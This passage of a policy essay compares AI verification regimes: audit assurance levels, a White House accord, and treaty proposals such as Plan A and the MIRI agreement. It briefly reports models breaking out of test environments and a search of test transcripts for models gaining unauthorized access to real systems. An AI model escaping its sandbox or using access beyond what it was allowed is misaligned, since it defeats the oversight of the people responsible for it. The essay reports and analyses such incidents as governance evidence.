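At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues considered this the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026, and they recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of risk across the company. At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors could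 rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organizationally feasible.

The scale measures confidence in an audit's findings, so a company can reach a high level and still get a bad report. Audits would extend beyond training runs to misuse, unintended behavior, security and social harms, and would include models that a company uses only internally. The most useful part for the claims in this field is the access Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have, including access to training processes and the allocation of compute.

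METR's October review fits AAL-1 at best, since the reviewers worked from a single company document. The autumn assessment came closer to AAL-2 because it drew on interviews and a lot of internal data, but it concentrated on one question. Neither could have ruled out deliberate deception. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require no audit, so compliance with them does not place a company on the scale. The level the Illinois audits reach will depend on what the auditors get to see.

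The Commission's powers are harder to place on the AAL scale. Unlike METR, the Commission can compel access, and an evaluation that combined documents, source code and experts could reach AAL-2. Legal force alone would not reach AAL-4, because a developer whose faked training records were consistent with each other might satisfy every request. None of these laws include the technical methods that could expose the faking, such as network taps and sampled re-execution.

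Current audits are of limited use between rival states. AAL-1 may be reasonable for a company that mostly wants to comply and fears its regulator. But a government that hid a training run would be trying to deceive the auditor, and only the top of the AAL scale is meant to rule out such deception.

Brundage and colleagues also say that auditors should disclose financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between a developer and an audit firm, and that companies should not be able to shop around for a lenient auditor. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that oversees American accounting firms, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR or other organizations that assess AI companies, so they know what access reviewers currently lack, but they also have an interest in the growth of this profession.

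### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's current term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links the accord's wording to recent cases in which models from three of the six companies broke out of their test environments.

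The accord sets out four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

The accord's steps are not enforceable, though its text leaves open turning them into law later. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. In *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, Eastland (2026) considers the support for outside auditors a real change, because administration officials had distrusted the groups best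 suited to the work. Several of the companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already promised to use independent evaluators.

The full text, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces, contains no FLOP threshold and nothing about datasets, checkpoints, or what an auditor may see. The auditor reports to the company's own board and has no duty to inform the public or the government. An audit at any assurance level would satisfy the text, including one based entirely on documents the company had selected.

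Mowshowitz still sees the accord as progress. He notes that Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed, although they had opposed an earlier plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a body to set AI standards. He most values the companies' agreement to meet regularly to set standards, since fear of competition law had discouraged such talks. Those meetings could produce a common format for training records, but the accord does not require one. He is less impressed by the board committees. OpenAI already had one, and in his view it either did not hear about problems before a serious incident or failed to act on them.

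### Whether disclosure leads to stronger checks

Supporters of weak rules often argue that such rules build the capacity for stronger ones, because companies learn to keep records, auditors learn what to ask for, and officials find out which information is useful. There is some evidence for this at Anthropic.

In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' cybersecurity tests for cases of unauthorized access to real systems and found three. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it discovered that the search had missed a set that contained a fourth case (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)). It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan, and found no further cases as serious. Preparing for outside review led Anthropic to find the gap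 in its own search before METR had reviewed anything.

Reviews have also changed what companies publish. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version as a result.

Other evidence supports the worry about false comfort. The examples that Anthropic kept out of its August report lowered METR's opinion of the company's monitoring, so anyone who had read only the public version would have been too optimistic. Brundage and colleagues argue more generally that transparency alone cannot justify trust, because many important details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. They also argue that companies in other industries have a poor record of checking their own work.

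Both effects can occur together, and which is larger probably depends on how much a disclosure gives officials to check. An EU notification gives them a list of declared runs that they can later compare with chip records, and a documented FLOP estimate gives them figures to test. A published safety framework gives them much less to check, since it describes what a company intends to do. The danger is greatest when a weak check replaces a stronger one, for example if legislators treat the accord's audits as a reason not to require anything more.

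Audits also go out of date. METR's review of the risks from automated research, published on November 5, covered models as of July 15, just over 16 weeks earlier. Beam's main training stages took about eight weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit list the assumptions behind its conclusions, and that those conclusions expire once an assumption no longer holds. Major releases and serious incidents would lead to a new review, and automated monitoring would cover the time in between.

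## Partial regimes compared with stricter ones

No existing law comes close to complete verification, and neither would any treaty that researchers have proposed, so governments have to choose among imperfect regimes. Work in economics and philosophy shows that the regime closest to the ideal can be the wrong choice.

### How to judge an institution that falls short

*The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), by the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, examines systems that work best only when several conditions hold at once. It shows that if one condition can't be met, meeting more of the others can make the system worse. A polluting monopoly is a common example. A monopolist keeps prices high and so produces less than competing firms would. Breaking up the monopoly lowers prices but increases output, and therefore pollution.

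Inspections can cause the same problem. Suppose a state can carry out a forbidden training run at a declared data center or build a secret one. A successful run is worth 100 to the state, getting caught costs it 50, and the secret site costs 40. Inspectors catch 35% of violations at declared sites and 15% at secret ones. The state can expect

declared site: 0.65 × 100 − 0.35 × 50 = 47.5

secret site: 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 50 − 40 = 37.5

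The state therefore cheats at the declared site. If inspectors raise detection there to 95% and change nothing else, cheating there has an expected loss of 42.5. The state builds the secret site instead, and its chance of getting caught falls from 35% to 15%. The better checks would deter the state from cheating only if inspectors also caught more than 40% of violations at secret sites.

Lipsey and Lancaster's result means that a verifier has to consider how a cheater would respond to each new check. They did not claim that partial improvements usually backfire.

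In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), the economist Harold Demsetz criticized the "nirvana approach" of comparing a real institution with a perfect one and concluding that the real one has failed. He wanted critics to compare it with other institutions that people could actually set up, taking their costs into account. By this standard, a critic who objects that a chip count would miss 1.5% of the world's AI computing power must also say what would find more of it and how much that would cost. Supporters of strict treaties likewise cannot fairly compare today's laws with a treaty that every government signs, funds and obeys.

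Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, argued in *What Do We Want from a Theory of Justice?* (2006) that people can rank two options without knowing what the best one would be. For example, they can tell which of two mountains is taller without knowing that Everest is the tallest. Knowing the best option may not help, because the option that more closely resembles it can still be the worse of the two. Someone who likes red wine best may prefer white wine to a mixture, although the mixture is closer to red. Sen also accepted that some pairs of options may have no clear ranking. A government could therefore conclude that two verification regimes are both better than none without deciding which of the two is better.

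These arguments suggest six questions for comparing regimes:

- Which violations would the regime catch?
- How surely and how soon would it catch them?
- What secrets would it expose?
- What would happen after a violation came to light?
- Could governments tighten the regime later?
- What would happen without it?

### Daley's declare-and-monitor agreement

Three of the four proposals compared here are agreements between rival states. The least restrictive is the reference case in Daley's essay, in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computation on covered chips. Runs above that threshold could be any size, as long as they were declared and monitored.

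National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal tampering. A secretariat that both governments controlled would receive narrowly defined reports on chip use and compare them with chip inventories. If the figures did not match, it could request managed access, an inspection in which the host can shield unrelated secrets. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach. Penalties could start with more inspections and go as far as suspending access to each other's markets.

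The agreement is meant to reduce surprise. A government that knows what its rival is training has less reason to assume the worst and mobilize in an emergency. Daley thinks the agreement is most likely to appeal to both sides if neither is sure that a lead would last. It could therefore fail if one side became sure of a lasting lead, which is when the stakes would be highest.

As Daley acknowledges, a compute threshold can miss hidden clusters, runs divided among several companies or countries, and strong models trained with better methods. The main danger is therefore false assurance. Suppose American intelligence would catch 30% of undeclared Chinese runs without an agreement, and the agreement's own checks would independently catch 20%. Together they would catch

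1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%

If American officials relied on the agreement and neglected intelligence until it caught only 5%, the combined figure would be

1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 24%

They would then be worse off than with no agreement, and probably more confident.

Daley proposes making the remaining uncertainty explicit. Independent teams would repeat the tests of each monitoring method and publish confidence intervals. A panel with security clearances, or one that both countries trusted, would handle the most sensitive tests and release its conclusions without explaining how to evade the system. The proposal would help officials who want to know how weak the checks are, but it would have less effect on those who prefer to say the problem is under control.

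The agreement would be fairly easy to tighten. A verifier with a list of declared runs, a chip inventory and trustworthy logs would already have much of what it needs to enforce a cap. The governments would still have to agree on the cap, a step Daley's proposal deliberately avoids.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published Plan A, a recommendation written as a story about the years up to 2040, in July 2026. In the story, superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would have arrived in 2030 if the United States and China had not made a deal.

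*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan's text, describes how the deal would work. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centers that each side could audit. Alexander expects the monitoring equipment to take one or two years to develop. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, all new training would stop while the governments negotiated, then resume under a capability ceiling that both countries raised together. In the mid-2030s, they would stop raising it at roughly the level of the best human experts and use systems at that level to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend.

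Plan A would expose far more than Daley's agreement would. Under what it calls Total Research Transparency, frontier developers would have to publish their algorithms and provide access to their models, though not release the weights. Each government could then see the other's research and object to anything that looked dangerous. Published algorithms would also help secret projects, so the plan tries to slow the discovery of better algorithms and rely more on additional chips.

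Those chips would be dangerous if the deal collapsed, so the plan includes "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". China would build its new data centers in Canada, within reach of American forces, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, within China's reach. Each country would be expected to destroy its own chips before the other could seize them.

A member of the Plan A team gave the team's rough odds in a discussion under the LessWrong copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. A secret project would have about one thirtieth of the computing power that leading laboratories had before the deal. The team gave such a project around a 10% chance of matching top human experts across the board by 2040 without being detected, and put the chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously degrade by then at about 50%. On these figures, even perfect chip tracking would remove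 only the smaller danger. Spending money on keeping the governments in the deal might do more good than spending it on finding the last 1% of chips.

Friedman criticizes Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that shared fear of AI does not settle who keeps the lead, who sets the ceiling or who inspects military sites. The plan would attract China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, but those concessions could make the deal unacceptable in Washington. If the deal instead preserved a large American lead, China might see it as containment.

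Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, accepts that a bargain would be hard to find, but replies that many agreements looked hopeless until circumstances changed. He points to the lockdowns and cash payments that became possible within weeks during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the same essay, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thinks a partial or poorly executed version of the plan would still be useful, because verification and strong transparency would provide much of the benefit on their own.

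Greenblatt's reply is better because a government can act on it without waiting for a crisis. But it does not fully answer Friedman. Transparency would be one of the hardest concessions for the leading country to make, so a reduced version of Plan A might have to leave it out.

The AI Futures Project also considered a stricter alternative, a complete shutdown of frontier development that it calls Plan S. It doubts that a shutdown would last and notes that a long one would give secret projects more time. It would still prefer Plan S if the deal were stable and more capable AI did little to help with safety.

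Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, prefers Plan S because he expects people and AI systems working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks an attempt at Plan A might still produce evidence that would persuade leaders to stop. Better verification would not resolve the disagreement, which is about how long treaties last and how hard alignment is.

### The MIRI agreement

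A group at MIRI published the strictest of the four proposals in November 2025, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people continued to use existing models.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |
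| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring |
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without a report |
| Cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s | Allowed only at a declared and monitored site |

Under the treaty, a developer would submit all its code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP before a monitored run. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing and confirm that it used only techniques on an approved list. They could not remove data or storage devices. A technical body could request checkpoints and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The treaty would therefore verify compute, data and checkpoints together, which none of the existing laws does.

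Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and bring it under monitoring. They would update their chip registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The treaty would count every broken chip as working until officials certified its destruction.

Many readers would object that the thresholds are too low. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and Beam's pre-training alone used more than three times that amount. Scher and colleagues at MIRI reply that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and that a limit set too high could be catastrophic. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* also cites the progress in algorithms that developers would make before the treaty took effect.

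Such progress has probably used up much of the margin already. MIRI set the treaty's ban slightly below DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and was near the state of the art in August 2025. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, as MIRI assumed, a developer could have matched that model with 10^24 FLOP by August 2026. At the more recent estimate of sixfold, half that would have been enough. The threshold, which critics consider far too low, would therefore now permit a model as capable as one that was close to the frontier when MIRI chose it.

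The low threshold also affects verification. The table uses the MIRI group's assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, under which each H100 is two and a half times as fast as in the earlier examples. The second column shows how easily the group thinks governments could find a hidden site.

| Hidden chips | Finding the site | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
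| 16 H100s | Not required | 2 years | 198 years |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | 116 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 116 days |

Inspectors would probably miss some violations of the ban, because a cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed its low compute threshold in less than two weeks. But the same cluster would need more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The low threshold therefore provides a buffer, since a cheater who crosses it undetected could still be far from the frontier.

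The buffer would shrink quickly if research continued. If training became six times more efficient each year, then after two years the 1,000 chips could match today's 10^26 FLOP run in about 32 days. The treaty would therefore also ban research into better training methods. This ban is the most controversial part of the proposal and the hardest to verify, since researchers can work out a new algorithm on a whiteboard.

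To enforce the research ban, governments would have to watch people as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research. Inspectors would interview them, intelligence agencies would look for secret projects, and whistleblowers would have protected ways to report violations. An authoritarian government could misuse all of these measures.

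Scher and colleagues concede the danger but argue that the alternative is worse, because without a treaty a private company may build superintelligence that only one to ten people control. They add that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. As safeguards, they propose narrow legal powers, shared international control and public reporting. The comparison is fair by Demsetz's standard, but it persuades only people who expect superintelligence soon. Others would see a large and certain loss of freedom in exchange for protection against a remote danger.

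In a discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, the project objected that limiting what researchers may tell one another would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any dangerous new algorithm, and either could use it in secret. Monitoring research might slow the spread of such algorithms to everyone else while giving them to the two states best able to hide a project.

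The treaty would have to cover the whole world to work. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause by both countries would last perhaps two years before someone else did. They acknowledge that neither government was concerned enough in 2025 to sign, though they note in the 2026 conference version of their paper that tens of thousands of people had called for a ban on developing superintelligence. They therefore include a staged version of the treaty that starts with confidence-building and transparency measures.

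### Preparing without a treaty

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, meaning research that AI systems do themselves. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) responded in August with 23 recommendations for the government and the companies. None depends on a treaty, and the paper does not recommend slowing research yet.

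IFP, the think tank that published the report, defines pacing as a conditional policy. Officials would set thresholds in advance for the kinds of automated research they consider dangerous. If a company passed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources to safer work, such as security research or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues are not sure that even this would do more good than harm, partly because the government might regulate counterproductively.

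*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version for the blog Noahpinion, proposes measures that would be worth taking even if the danger from AI never materialized. It sets five tests. A measure should target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the use of existing AI, and cost little or bring clear benefits in any case. It should not put cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that somebody is likely to abuse.

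The recommendations cover transparency, government expertise, risk management, verification technology, resilience, competition with China and diplomacy. On transparency, Fist and colleagues recommend that companies publish more about how AI progress happens and how much of their research is now done by AI. They note that OpenAI described the architecture and data of GPT-3 in detail in 2020. They would leave such publication voluntary but want Congress to require other disclosures, including reports of serious incidents and of how companies manage the risks of automated research.

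Two bills in Congress would create legal duties that cover models a company never releases. This matters because a laboratory may use its strongest model for research long before the public sees it. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would cover internal models that show, without prompting, that they can greatly speed up AI research.

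This approach would catch few violations, because it forbids no training run and leaves little to violate except the reporting duties. Voluntary disclosure may also conflict with Fist and colleagues' own test about cautious companies, because a company that publishes its methods helps rivals that publish nothing. They answer that the leading laboratories probably know most of the technical information already, and they would let the most sensitive breakthroughs stay confidential.

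The main argument against waiting, made in the MIRI group's paper, is that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a government that waits for a threshold may act too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would require much more intrusive checks. While governments waited, chips would continue to spread and states might build secret data centers.

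Fist and colleagues would reply that their preferred form of pacing will be impossible unless preparation starts now. This is persuasive up to a point, because every treaty discussed here needs verification technology and officials who understand it, and a government can fund both without anyone else's consent. But preparation can become an excuse for delay, so it would help to set dates and budgets for the verification work and decide who has the authority to act when a threshold is crossed.

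Fist and colleagues recommend extending the American lead over China, partly to gain time and bargaining power, but this could undermine their other recommendations. A larger lead might make China more eager for a deal to halt the race. If Friedman is right, it might also convince China that any deal would lock in its inferiority.

### The four proposals under the same questions

| Question | Daley's agreement | Plan A | MIRI agreement | Preparation (Fist and colleagues) |
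|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which violations would it catch? | Large undeclared runs | Undeclared runs and models above a shared ceiling | Runs above 10^24 FLOP, unmonitored clusters and banned research | Mostly failures to report |
| How surely and how soon? | No estimate; needs monitoring during training | About a 10% chance that a secret project succeeds undetected by 2040 | Large sites within weeks; small sites and research much less surely | Depends on what companies disclose |
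| What would it expose? | Narrow reports on chip use | Algorithms, models and chip locations | Code, data, checkpoints, chip locations and researchers' activities | Company information, some of it only to the government |
| What happens after detection? | More inspections, then loss of market access | Negotiation; destruction of data centers if the deal collapses | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the project | Incentives to shift resources |
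| Could governments tighten it? | Yes, by adding a cap | Yes, by holding or lowering the ceiling | Yes, by changing the thresholds | Yes, if the technology is ready |
| What happens without it? | Rivals learn of large runs late | A fast race to superintelligence | The same race, which MIRI expects to end in catastrophe | Governments face the same choices with less knowledge |

The options in the table rank differently on different criteria. The MIRI agreement would prohibit the most, but it would also expose the most and is the least likely to find signatories. Preparation scores lowest on detection, but it is the only option that one country can begin alone. It is also compatible with the other three, so hoping for a treaty is not a reason to reject it.

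### A weaker agreement that beats a stricter one

Suppose that, without any agreement, a rival has a 20% chance of completing a dangerous training run by surprise in the next three years. A strict ban would reduce the chance to 2%, and a declare-and-monitor agreement would reduce it to 12%. If both were available, the ban would protect better.

Now suppose that neither government would sign the ban. Holding out for it leaves the risk at 20%. If the weaker agreement has a 50% chance of success, pursuing it gives an expected risk of

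0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 20% = 16%

A small chance of getting the ban would not change the choice. With a 5% chance, the expected risk of holding out is

0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 20% = 19.1%

The ban is the better goal only if its chance of success exceeds about 22%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a negotiator should consider both how likely each agreement is and how well it would work.

The result also depends on whether the weaker agreement makes the stricter one easier or harder to reach. It could help by producing chip inventories, trained inspectors and tested equipment, which is the reasoning behind MIRI's staged version, or hinder by making the problem look solved. After the limited test ban of 1963, governments took another 33 years to conclude a comprehensive treaty. The negotiators in this example should hold out for the ban if signing a weak AI agreement would use up support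 that would otherwise give the ban a better than 22% chance.

A clause requiring the parties to review the agreement after a year or two would reduce this danger. The weaker agreement could also expire unless they renewed it, so that doing nothing would not be the easiest choice.

### A partial regime that is worse than none

Plan A would allow more data centers while restricting their most dangerous uses. Tom Davidson warns in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that the chips in them would make a race to superintelligence much faster and riskier if the deal broke down. Whether the plan would still be worth trying depends on how dangerous the world would be without it.

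The table compares a world where the default risk of an AI catastrophe is modest with one where it is high. It uses the team's 50% estimate of the chance that the deal dissolves or degrades, and treats every such case as a full collapse. The other figures are illustrative.

| | Modest default risk | High default risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no deal | 10% | 60% |
| Risk if the deal holds | 5% | 30% |
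| Risk if the deal collapses | 40% | 80% |
| Overall risk with the deal | 22.5% | 55% |

In the first world, the deal more than doubles the risk even though it works well half the time. Davidson says this could happen because the data centers built under the deal would end a chip shortage that might otherwise have prevented AI systems from rapidly improving one another. In the second world, the deal reduces the risk slightly, because a race was likely to end badly anyway.

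Destroying the data centers when the deal collapses would remove most of the added danger. If destruction returned the risk to its default level, it would have to succeed in at least 83% of collapses for the deal to break even in the first world. Nobody has tested whether a government would destroy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of its own equipment, or whether its rival would wait for it to do so. A failed inspection or a crisis over Taiwan could also end the deal while giving one side time to move first.

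According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that building more data centers makes sense only if fast scaling brings large benefits and both verification and the destruction of the chips are reliable.

The parties could keep the monitoring and drop the expansion. One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion proposed a version of Plan A that would restrict the supply of chips and let research on algorithms continue, and guessed that this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. This version would leave fewer chips for a race if the deal collapsed, but the computation needed for a dangerous model would keep falling, so inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters.

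The MIRI agreement reduces the danger of a sudden race by stopping research as well as large training runs, but it leaves existing chips in place. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could use them to break out quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, giving other countries much longer to respond. The MIRI group chose the more permissive version because it wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI and thought a stricter treaty would be even harder to get signed.
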